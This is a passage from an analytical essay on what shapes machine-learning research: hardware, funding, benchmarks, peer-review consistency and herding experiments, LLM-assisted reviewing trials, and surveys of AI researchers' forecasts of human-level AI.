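Some ideas that lost out were poorly suited to existing hardware. Hooker mentions capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They needed operations that ran slowly on existing chips. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) gives the example of spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as brain cells do. These could use much less energy, but standard hardware runs them poorly.

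Fishman and Hancox-Li also give an example that hardware can't explain. In the brain, a cell transforms each of its inputs separately before adding them up. Programmers could copy this in many artificial networks by changing a single line of code, but few have. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute this to researchers not being interested in imitating biology. An idea may therefore be unpopular because it lost the hardware lottery, because few people were interested in it to begin with, or because it doesn't work very well.

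Hooker recognises that nobody can rerun history with different chips to find out. Researchers do have some influence over which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for machines that are not yet widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. Today that influence mostly reinforces transformers, the leading method, because the largest customers for new chips want to run them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it in several steps. The field has not neglected it entirely, since Google demonstrated a text diffusion model in May 2025.

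### Who pays, and for what

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews by Sireesh Gururaja and colleagues with 26 language researchers. The oldest remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came without required results, and a small community in which people knew and trusted each other's work. One said DARPA changed in 2001, when Anthony Tether became its director. Before then, this person said, the agency had funded crazy ideas that just might be a breakthrough, but under Tether the message was "show me the metrics". Some interviewees regretted that ideas that did not score well immediately could no longer get funding, and gave neural networks before 2011 as an example.

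These memories come from people who did well under the old system, in which long-term funding helped unusual ideas only if their inventors knew the right people. Koch and Peterson quote an interview in which Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, recalled that students of a few famous professors were "in" and others were not. The old DARPA also gave its long-term funding to symbolic AI, while Frank Rosenblatt's neural networks were underfunded.

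Companies have since overtaken governments as the main source of money. About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to work in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020, according to MIT Sloan's account of research published in 2023 by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, when their models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. Their share of leading models has stayed above 90%, as the 2025 figure given earlier shows. Governments still fund AI research. The American defence department asked for $1.8 billion for AI research and development in 2024, according to *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024).

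Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to sort AI preprints by topic and measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics. The variety of topics had stopped growing in recent years even as the number of papers rose fast. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than university papers and had more influence. They concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power, and gave less attention to other methods, ethics and uses in health.

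"Stopped growing" is a weaker finding than "narrowing" suggests. Koch and Peterson's own publication counts support a similar qualification. Papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, while the number on other methods stayed roughly level. Those other methods lost most of their share of the field, but not all of their researchers left.

Moving to a company may also change what a researcher produces. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* finds that young, highly cited academics are the most likely to move, and that their papers afterwards tend to be less novel and have less impact. However, companies keep some of their best work secret, so published papers may be a poor guide to the work these researchers do there.

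For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML and recorded the reasons given for each paper's importance. Performance, efficiency, novelty and the ability to generalise were among the most common. Only 15% of the papers connected the work to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. The 1% figure is probably out of date, because NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement about wider effects in 2020, after all of these papers had appeared. Researchers also normally give technical reasons in technical papers, so the study is more useful as a record of what earns praise within the field, and therefore of what its members practise judging.

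The same standards are spreading to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015, the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than total output in all four broad areas of science. The number using regression, an older statistical method that shows how each factor relates to a result, has stagnated or grown more slowly than total output in the field. Regression is often less accurate, but it lets a doctor see how much a patient's age contributed to a prediction.

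### The case for common tests

Many of the people who know these problems best still defend benchmarks, because a common test lets researchers with an unpopular approach show that it works better. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and says it took striking results on a widely understood benchmark to start changing minds. He thinks this could have taken many more years without ImageNet. Reviewers in the 2000s relied on their own judgement when they rejected neural-network papers, and critics of benchmarks want the field to rely more on that kind of judgement.

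Shared benchmarks also let newcomers contribute. A student can download a dataset that cost a large institution millions to collect, and can show that an idea works without having connections to well-known researchers. Protein scientists have held a contest in predicting protein shapes every two years since 1994. When AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020, they had little reason to dispute the result, even though its makers came from outside their field.

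*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says of benchmarks that "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Statisticians had a good theoretical reason to expect them to fail. If thousands of people try methods on the same public test and keep whatever scores best, they may end up with methods that suit the quirks of that test. Researchers who made fresh test sets for old benchmarks found much less of this than the theory had led them to expect.

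Complaints about the neglect of theory have met a similar reply. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at NeurIPS, compared deep learning to alchemy because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun replied much as he had in his 2007 talk, and said that choosing methods because they are easier to analyse is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Every field has some standard for what counts as good work, and a standard based on theory had earlier steered researchers away from neural networks.

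Researchers may also converge on one method because it is better. Before 2012, several families of methods scored about equally well and none had a lasting lead. Deep learning then pulled ahead on images, speech and translation, which different groups tested on different data, so it is not surprising that researchers switched. Koch and Peterson, who coined the critical label for this convergence, accept that it has brought AI closer to its original goal of general intelligence than free exploration did.

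These arguments are strongest for questions that a benchmark can answer, such as which of two existing methods works better on a given kind of data. They do less to show that the field is dividing its effort sensibly between methods that work now and methods that might work later, because no benchmark measures a method's future potential.

### Have language models locked the field in?

François Chollet, who wrote the widely used deep-learning software Keras, told Koch and Peterson that companies could always "squeeze some extra juice out of scale" by spending more. He estimated that raising the cost of a training run from $1 million to $100 million had made models perhaps twice as good. He expected researchers to explore new directions only when the current one stopped producing improvements. In a 2024 interview, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten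 years, because it had led other companies to stop publishing their best research and its success had drawn almost everyone into work on language models.

LeCun has called language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI and has advised students not to work on them. He thinks a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves, for instance from video, and that text contains too little information about this. Richard Sutton similarly objects that language models imitate people instead of learning from experience.

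These critics claim that language models cannot reach general intelligence and that the field's concentration on them is delaying something better. People often treat these as one claim, but the second could be true even if the first is false, because language models might reach general intelligence more slowly than another approach would.

Few people can give a neglected method as much money and effort as the leading one has had, but tests at several smaller sizes can suggest early on whether it would still lose. Suppose the leading method makes errors on 10% of a task, and every tenfold increase in computing power cuts its error rate by a fifth. A rival starts at 15% but cuts its error rate by 35% each time. At the smallest size, the rival looks much worse. With 100 times the computing power, the leader's error rate is 6.4% and the rival's is 6.3%. Someone who had measured both methods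 at two or three sizes could have predicted this, though such trends do not always continue.

In computer vision, for example, transformers held the top five places on ImageNet by 2022, and many researchers believed that convolutional networks, the older design, could not match them when both had huge amounts of data. Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2023 by training convolutional networks on about four billion images. The networks matched the published results of transformers that had used similar amounts of computing power. The belief that justified much of the switch was therefore wrong, at least for this task. But the convolutional networks did no better than the transformers, so the field had not lost much accuracy by switching.

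A field's response to a successful rival also helps show whether it is locked in, since the expense and effort of switching would keep a locked-in field from using even a component it accepted was better. A standard transformer compares every word with every other, which takes a lot of computation. By 2025 Nvidia and Alibaba had both released language models that replace most of these comparisons with a less computationally demanding process closer to a recurrent network. Developers therefore seem willing to change parts of the design. It is less clear that they would abandon the whole approach, and nobody has yet produced a result that would test this.

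Tests designed by critics provide a third kind of evidence. In 2019 Chollet published a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require the solver to work out a new rule from a few examples. He meant them to reward learning something new over recalling training data. Language models did badly on them for five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power, and Chollet called this a genuine advance. The score is hard to attribute to a benchmark that favours language models, because one of their leading critics designed it.

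People still disagree about what o3's result meant. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. Supporters of language models counted the result as a success for them, while critics thought the added training had made up for what language models lacked. Much of the lock-in dispute depends on what counts as "the current approach". The field had already moved beyond it by 2024 if the phrase means predicting text with ever larger networks, but not if it covers any large neural network that starts from text.

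The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against the view that the approach was nearing its limits. The Navier–Stokes problem also avoids most of the objections to benchmarks. Mathematicians chose it long before language models existed, so it wasn't picked to suit them. No model could have trained on the answer, because none was known, and the result was checked formally instead of being left to reviewers' opinions.

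The charge of lock-in is about what another method could have done with the same resources, which the proof does not show. The proof also comes from a subject where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Training by reward works best where such checks are easy, for the same reason that DARPA began by counting correct words. Progress may therefore be fastest on problems that are easy to score, and researchers who judge the whole field by those problems could expect too much progress on others.

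Chollet and LeCun have both started companies to pursue other methods, so investors are funding some of the experiments that could prove the critics right. The sums are small compared with what the largest companies spend on language models. A clear success would be much harder to dismiss than a failure, which could result from either a wrong idea or too small a budget.

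## Experiments on conformity and peer review

Publication records show that machine-learning researchers have converged on certain methods, but not whether anyone kept quiet to fit in. Experimenters can test this more directly by changing what people know about each other's opinions and seeing whether their judgements change.

### The evidence for groupthink

Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s from histories of American government. He chose four decisions that had ended badly: neglecting the defence of Pearl Harbor, advancing into North Korea, invading Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, and escalating the war in Vietnam. He compared them with two that he thought leaders had made well, the Marshall Plan and the response to the Cuban missile crisis. Janis concluded that groupthink is likely when a group is close-knit and isolated, its leader pushes a favourite option,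 and it has no methodical way of making decisions.

Janis knew how each decision had turned out before he looked for symptoms, so these cases could suggest the theory but not test it. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the tests that followed. In the most ambitious test, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared historians' accounts of ten decisions with a standard profile of groupthink. They agreed with Janis about which of his original cases fitted, and found that faulty organisation and procedures made groups seek agreement. But they found no support for a central claim of the theory, that close-knit groups are more prone to seek agreement.

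The theory is also flexible enough to be hard to refute. One psychologist found that President Nixon's advisers during the Watergate cover-up were not a close-knit group. Janis replied that only five of the 12 people in that analysis had made the important decisions, and that those five were close.

Laboratory research has not settled whether groupthink theory is right. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results. Groupthink is therefore a weak explanation for a consensus unless separate evidence shows that people suppressed their doubts. That evidence may be hard to find even where the theory is right. Esser describes a reanalysis of six supposed cases of groupthink, which concluded that in four of them the members had come to believe what the group believed, so an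 anonymous survey of those four groups would have found sincere agreement.

### Conformity that can be measured

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s measured conformity much more directly. A participant joined six to eight people who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and in some rounds all of Asch's helpers gave the same wrong answer. People almost never make this mistake alone, so the group caused nearly all the errors. According to *The power of social influence*, the 123 participants gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time in those rounds, and 44 close replications found an average of 25%. About three quarters of participants gave in at least once, but *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that most answers were still independent.

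Asch's groups had no leader and no loyalty to protect, so people can conform without the conditions that Janis described. But unlike Asch's line-matching task, judging a research paper usually has no obvious right answer, so a reviewer who changes a score after reading a colleague's opinion may have learned something from it rather than conformed.

Experts move towards each other's scores even when they learn nothing else. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which medical researchers scored grant applications and then saw scores attributed to other reviewers, which the experimenters had invented and randomly set higher or lower than the participant's own. 47% of the participants changed their scores, all but one of them towards the invented scores. However, grant reviewers are normally expected to reach agreement, so some may have changed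 their scores without changing their opinion of the application.

### Two committees, one paper

At a machine-learning conference, three or four reviewers usually score each paper and discuss it, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, recommends a decision. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS gave about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports those from 2021.

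| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| The same figure if committees chose at random | 74% | 77% |

The committees did better than random selection, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review with different reviewers. The 2014 figure is rough because it is based on so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would have kept between 38% and 64% of the accepted papers.

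These figures don't show how much acceptance depends on chance, because they don't show how the papers differ. Suppose that, of every 1,000 papers in 2021, 92 were so good that any committee would accept them, and each of the other 908 had a 15% chance. A committee would accept about 227 papers, and a second committee would accept about 112 of the same ones, which matches the results. About 60% of the accepted papers would then have been accepted by chance. But the results would be the same if every committee rejected the weakest 540 papers and gave each of the other 460 slightly less than a 50% chance. In that case, chance would determine which of those 460 papers were accepted.

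A third committee could distinguish between these possibilities. If some papers are certain to get in, it would accept about 85% of the papers that both other committees accepted. If none are, it would accept about half of them.

The 2014 papers' citations fit the coin toss better. Cortes and Lawrence checked them seven years later and found no correlation with reviewers' scores among the 414 accepted papers. Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real, at 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, though.

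Small groups can also each be unanimous and still disagree with each other. For 24 papers in 2021, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other was unanimous for rejection. The committees agreed even less about which papers to highlight. One chose 29 papers for talks or other highlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A reader who learns about the field from its most prominent papers is therefore relying on the choices that the committees were least likely to agree on.

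Researchers often complain that growth has made reviewing more random. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign of this between 2014 and 2021. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated from public scores that two committees at ICLR would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend. However, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, used scores from before discussion and estimated that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of a paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. Up to 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but fewer papers stood out from the rest.

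### What discussion changes

Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more after discussion. The correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during the 2025 review process. Authors' replies and other reviewers' arguments may have corrected mistakes, or reviewers may have given way to each other.

Comparing separate committees helps to show whether discussion makes reviewers more accurate or only makes them agree more. If discussion usually brought reviewers closer to the truth about a paper, two committees discussing the same paper should move closer to each other. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what would happen if ICLR reviewers changed their scores as they really had in 2025 but learned nothing new. The correlation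 between scores still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about 60% of the real increase, but the share of selected papers that deserved their places fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions do contain new information, so the simulation shows that agreement can rise while selection gets worse, but it doesn't estimate the actual harm.

One suspected cause is that whoever speaks first sways the rest. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, using 1,544 papers at ICML 2020, most of which seemed borderline. For a random half, they asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the least favourable to join. For the other half, they reversed the order. Many reviewers ignored the request, but the opening speakers' scores still differed, averaging 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in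 the second on a six-point scale.

Which reviewer spoke first made no detectable difference to scores. The conference accepted 21% of the papers when a favourable reviewer opened the discussion and 25% when an unfavourable one did. This gap could easily be due to chance, and herding would produce a gap in the opposite direction. Reviewers converged on the average of their original scores regardless of who spoke first.

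The result is probably partly due to how conferences organise reviewing. All reviewers had written their own opinions before the discussion began, whereas in an information cascade people see earlier choices before making their own. The trial therefore suggests that collecting independent opinions first offers some protection against influence. It does not show that researchers would be unaffected by hearing a famous colleague's view before forming their own.

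### Rejections, citations and unwelcome results

Reviewers may also respond to facts about a paper that have little to do with its quality. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh and colleagues asked 133 inexperienced reviewers, mostly master's and doctoral students, to review 19 papers. Those told that a paper had previously been rejected scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a plausible range of 0.24 to 1.30 points. Senior reviewers might behave differently, but about 35% of reviewers at ICML 2020 were fairly junior.

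An earlier rejection is some evidence against a paper, so it could be reasonable for reviewers to mark it down slightly. However, the NeurIPS experiments show that this evidence is weak, since a different committee might have accepted the same paper. When reviewers know that a paper was rejected before, one unlucky rejection can make another more likely.

The evidence on whether reviewers favour papers that cite them is observational, because nobody could randomly change the papers' reference lists. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) compared reviewers whose work a paper cited with reviewers whose work it did not, adjusting for expertise, seniority and the quality of the paper. Cited reviewers gave scores about 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale at an economics and computing conference, and up to 0.42 points higher on a six-point scale at ICML 2020.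 The advantage is small, since a full extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11% on average. It would tend to favour papers that build on the work of established reviewers over papers that don't.

None of these studies varied whether a paper's findings agreed with what its reviewers believed. Michael Mahoney did so in a 1977 study outside machine learning, sending reviewers versions of a manuscript with the same method but different results. Reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their theory. A similar trial at a machine-learning conference, perhaps with results for and against scaling, would test more directly whether the field resists unwelcome evidence.

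### AI in the review process

Feedback from language models is now another influence that reviewers share. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of all ICLR 2025 reviews to receive automated feedback on vague, mistaken or rude comments. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Researchers who did not know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative.

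*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether permitting reviewers to use AI affects decisions. Researchers who submitted 16,877 papers to ICML 2026 had agreed to let reviewers use language models for limited help, such as understanding a paper or polishing their prose. The organisers randomly moved a tenth of these papers to a policy that banned all such use. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were almost identical.

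The experiment tested rules on the use of language models, and many reviewers broke them. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those with limited permission reported at least one forbidden use. The ban still had some effect. Software that detects AI writing classified 59% of reviews of the reassigned papers as human-written under the ban, compared with 37% under the looser policy.

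If AI had made reviewers of the same paper err in the same direction, their errors would have cancelled out less and papers' average scores would have varied more. The standard deviation of those averages was slightly lower where AI was allowed, at 0.72 compared with 0.74. This is reassuring, but the AI gave only limited help with reading and wording, so the experiment is a weak test of what would happen if reviewers let AI judge the papers. NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that goes further, comparing unassisted reviewing with open-ended and structured use of a built-in AI assistant.

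Handing decisions to AI could make them look more reliable than they are. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can be significantly more consistent than human ones. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would also agree perfectly if they accepted papers based on the number of references. A model biased against some kind of research would reject it every time.

### Papers that reviewers never see

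All the conference experiments start with a finished paper. A researcher who expects reviewers to dislike an idea may never work on it, and even a perfectly fair committee can judge only the papers it receives. Much of the pressure to beat benchmark scores acts earlier, when researchers choose projects. Identifying the abandoned ideas would require asking researchers what they dropped and why, preferably soon afterward.

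The consistency experiments also miss any prejudice that reviewers share, just as disagreement in surveys of forecasters does not reveal the errors that forecasters share. If both committees in 2021 rejected an unusual paper for the same bad reason, the decision counted as consistent. A second committee might well have agreed with the one that rejected papers on neural networks in 2007. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a review covering many fields, notes that highly novel research sometimes has difficulty passing peer review and ends up in less prestigious journals than it deserves.

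Random disagreement between committees can help unorthodox papers. If such a paper has a 25% chance with any committee and committees decide independently, an author who tries four conferences has a 68% chance of getting it into at least one. If every committee applied the same standards in the same way, a paper that failed once would always fail. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue that when errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be better because they do not always exclude the same kind of paper. They traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, and 427 of those had appeared at other conferences or in journals. But random disagreement only helps authors who can keep resubmitting, and it helps less where reviewers learn about earlier rejections.

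## Surveys of what AI researchers believe

Over the past decade, several groups have surveyed thousands of researchers about what they expect from AI in general, which a reviewer's score for one paper reveals little about. The surveys show no consensus about when AI will match people at every kind of work. Researchers agree more about some other things, including whether today's methods are enough, though many seem unaware that they agree.

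### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed authors from leading AI venues since 2016. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider when machines could do the work rather than when anyone would use them. A similar question is about the full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

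| Survey | Venues sampled | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The years 2060 and 2047 are when the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%. Newspapers often mistakenly call them the median answers.

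The rounds are fairly easy to compare because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all the earlier questions. The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two rounds. The larger sample does not explain the change, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from the four new venues had much the same opinions as authors from the original two.

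Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, respondents expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a task expected in 2030 could not move 13 years earlier. Still, ChatGPT may have changed researchers' general sense of how fast AI was moving more than their view of any one task.

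Sarma and colleagues describe a moving-horizon bias, in which forecasters put human-level AI roughly 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked, but they caution that the evidence comes from a small set of forecasts. The AI Impacts dates do not fit this pattern well, because they were 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. An earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, does not fit it well either. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that survey's median estimate as an even chance by 2040–2050, about 27 to 38 years ahead, although it used a less demanding definition of high-level machine intelligence.

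In all three AI Impacts rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. Both groups publish at the same conferences and see the same results, so the technical evidence probably doesn't explain the difference.

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, the same month that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Todd cited this round's median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major mathematical problem. The opinions were 21 months old when they were published, and many of the respondents had surely changed their minds by then. Anyone who cites a survey of AI researchers should check when the researchers answered it.

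Researchers who dislike the questions may also decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of about 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. One refusal does not bias a survey of 2,778 people, but if many sceptics declined for the same reason, the respondents would seem more worried than the field as a whole, and comparing them by country or seniority would not reveal the bias.

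### How the wording changes the date

Grace and colleagues worded every question about timing in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one wording. Half the respondents received a probability and estimated the number of years ("in how many years will there be a 50% chance?"), while the other half received a number of years and estimated the probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). A person with a settled opinion should give consistent answers either way.

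In the raw responses to the 2023 HLMI question, which Adamczewski lists, the wording changed the median forecast by a factor of two. Respondents asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median reached 50% only at 40 years. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, so the two groups must have held nearly the same views before they read the question. Combining the wordings gives a date in between, but nobody knows which wording comes closer to what researchers think, or whether most of them had an opinion before they were asked.

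The gap between tasks and occupations is larger still. In 2023 the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and in 2116 for full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too, and full automation should come no later than HLMI or very soon after it. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it is not specific to one sample.

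Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to differences in what respondents read first. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine replacing a priest or a nursery teacher may add several decades to their estimate. People asked about "every task" may instead picture the kind of work they do at a computer. Only respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would suffer no major disruption, but this seems unlikely to account for the 69-year difference.

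For a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. For example, an area that covered a quarter of the distance in ten years would need another 30 at the same speed. Projecting each person's answer forward this way gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the HLMI forecast and far from the one for occupations. The projection ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said slower.

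The wording of a question also affects answers about danger. Grace and colleagues asked in several ways how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something equally bad. The share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the phrasing. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most of them were not preoccupied with existential threats, and calls the result "a very different story".

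The two results are compatible, since someone can think there is a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe this century and still worry mostly about fake videos. An open question shows what comes to mind, while a question about probability shows what number people give once the subject has been raised. Reporting only one of the results would mislead readers about the field.

The UCL survey also had a much lower response rate than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 4% compared with 15%. AI Impacts made this comparison in defending its own method, and added that the UCL team did not appear to report any efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, but a large sample does not make up for a low response rate if the 96% who did not respond hold different views.

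### From scattered answers to a single curve

Each respondent to the HLMI question gave three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a type of skewed curve, to each person's points, then averaged the resulting probabilities for each year.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through three points. In one case that Adamczewski shows, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. However, Adamczewski found that using a more flexible curve, which matched every point exactly, barely changed the combined result. Errors in different people's curves apparently cancel out or occur where they have little effect on the average.

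Averaging has a much bigger effect. Averaging the years would give a useless result, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem but can produce a number that hardly anybody believes. If half a group thinks something is certain by 2080 and the other half thinks it has no chance, the average is 50%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that everyone is unsure. The answers on occupations look rather like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%.

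The uncertainty in an average forecast of a yes-or-no event comes partly from disagreement between people and partly from each person's own doubt. If the average probability is p, the total variance is p(1 − p), and the part due to disagreement is the variance of people's individual probabilities. Disagreement accounts for none of the total when everyone gives the same probability, and for all of it when some people say 0% and the rest say 100%.

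This can be applied to the forecasts for HLMI within 40 years, where the 15th-percentile answer was 10%, the median was 50% and the 85th-percentile answer was 95%. If, as an approximation, 30% of respondents gave the lowest answer, 40% the middle one and 30% the highest, the average is 51.5%, the total variance is about 0.25, and the variance between respondents is about 0.11. Disagreement would then account for roughly 43% of the uncertainty, which cannot be seen from a single curve that rises gently through 50%.

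Adamczewski proposes combining the task and occupation questions instead of choosing between them, and shading the range that covers the middle half of respondents. With the median respondent in place of the average, the combined answers give a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski is very unsure that the median is better than the mean. Pooling the two questions is also debatable, because it treats a puzzling contradiction as ordinary noise. Showing the range of answers is much easier to defend, and it would discourage people from favoring the HLMI date. Adamczewski documents that they quote it far more often than the later date for occupations, although Grace and colleagues give both equal prominence.

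### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Impacts surveys draw a new sample each time, so when the average changes it is hard to know whether people changed their minds or different people answered. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations. Because fewer than half are computer scientists or work in the AI industry, a LEAP median is not a measure of what machine-learning researchers believe. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who are people selected for unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

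*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* set out to map the full range of expert views, which is wide. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the experts' forecasts of how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered by AI. The top quarter said 50% and the bottom quarter said 10%. A company would plan its research budget very differently depending on which number it used, and it could not tell from the median alone that experts disagreed so much.

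Most people on the panel changed their minds slowly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their ratings of AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at level 8 and the rise of humans is at level 10. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and April–May 2026, the average rating rose by only 0.20 points, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average moved by 0.39 points. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than that.

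This means that over nine months of rapid progress, about one person in nine became substantially less impressed by AI's prospects. They may have had good reasons, or they may have answered carelessly the second time. Either way, most people in a group can watch the same events and still disagree about what they mean.

Respondents in the 2026 wave were also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition leaves out plumbing and surgery, which HLMI includes, and allows the machine to cost more than a person.

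The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a slightly earlier year, 2047.

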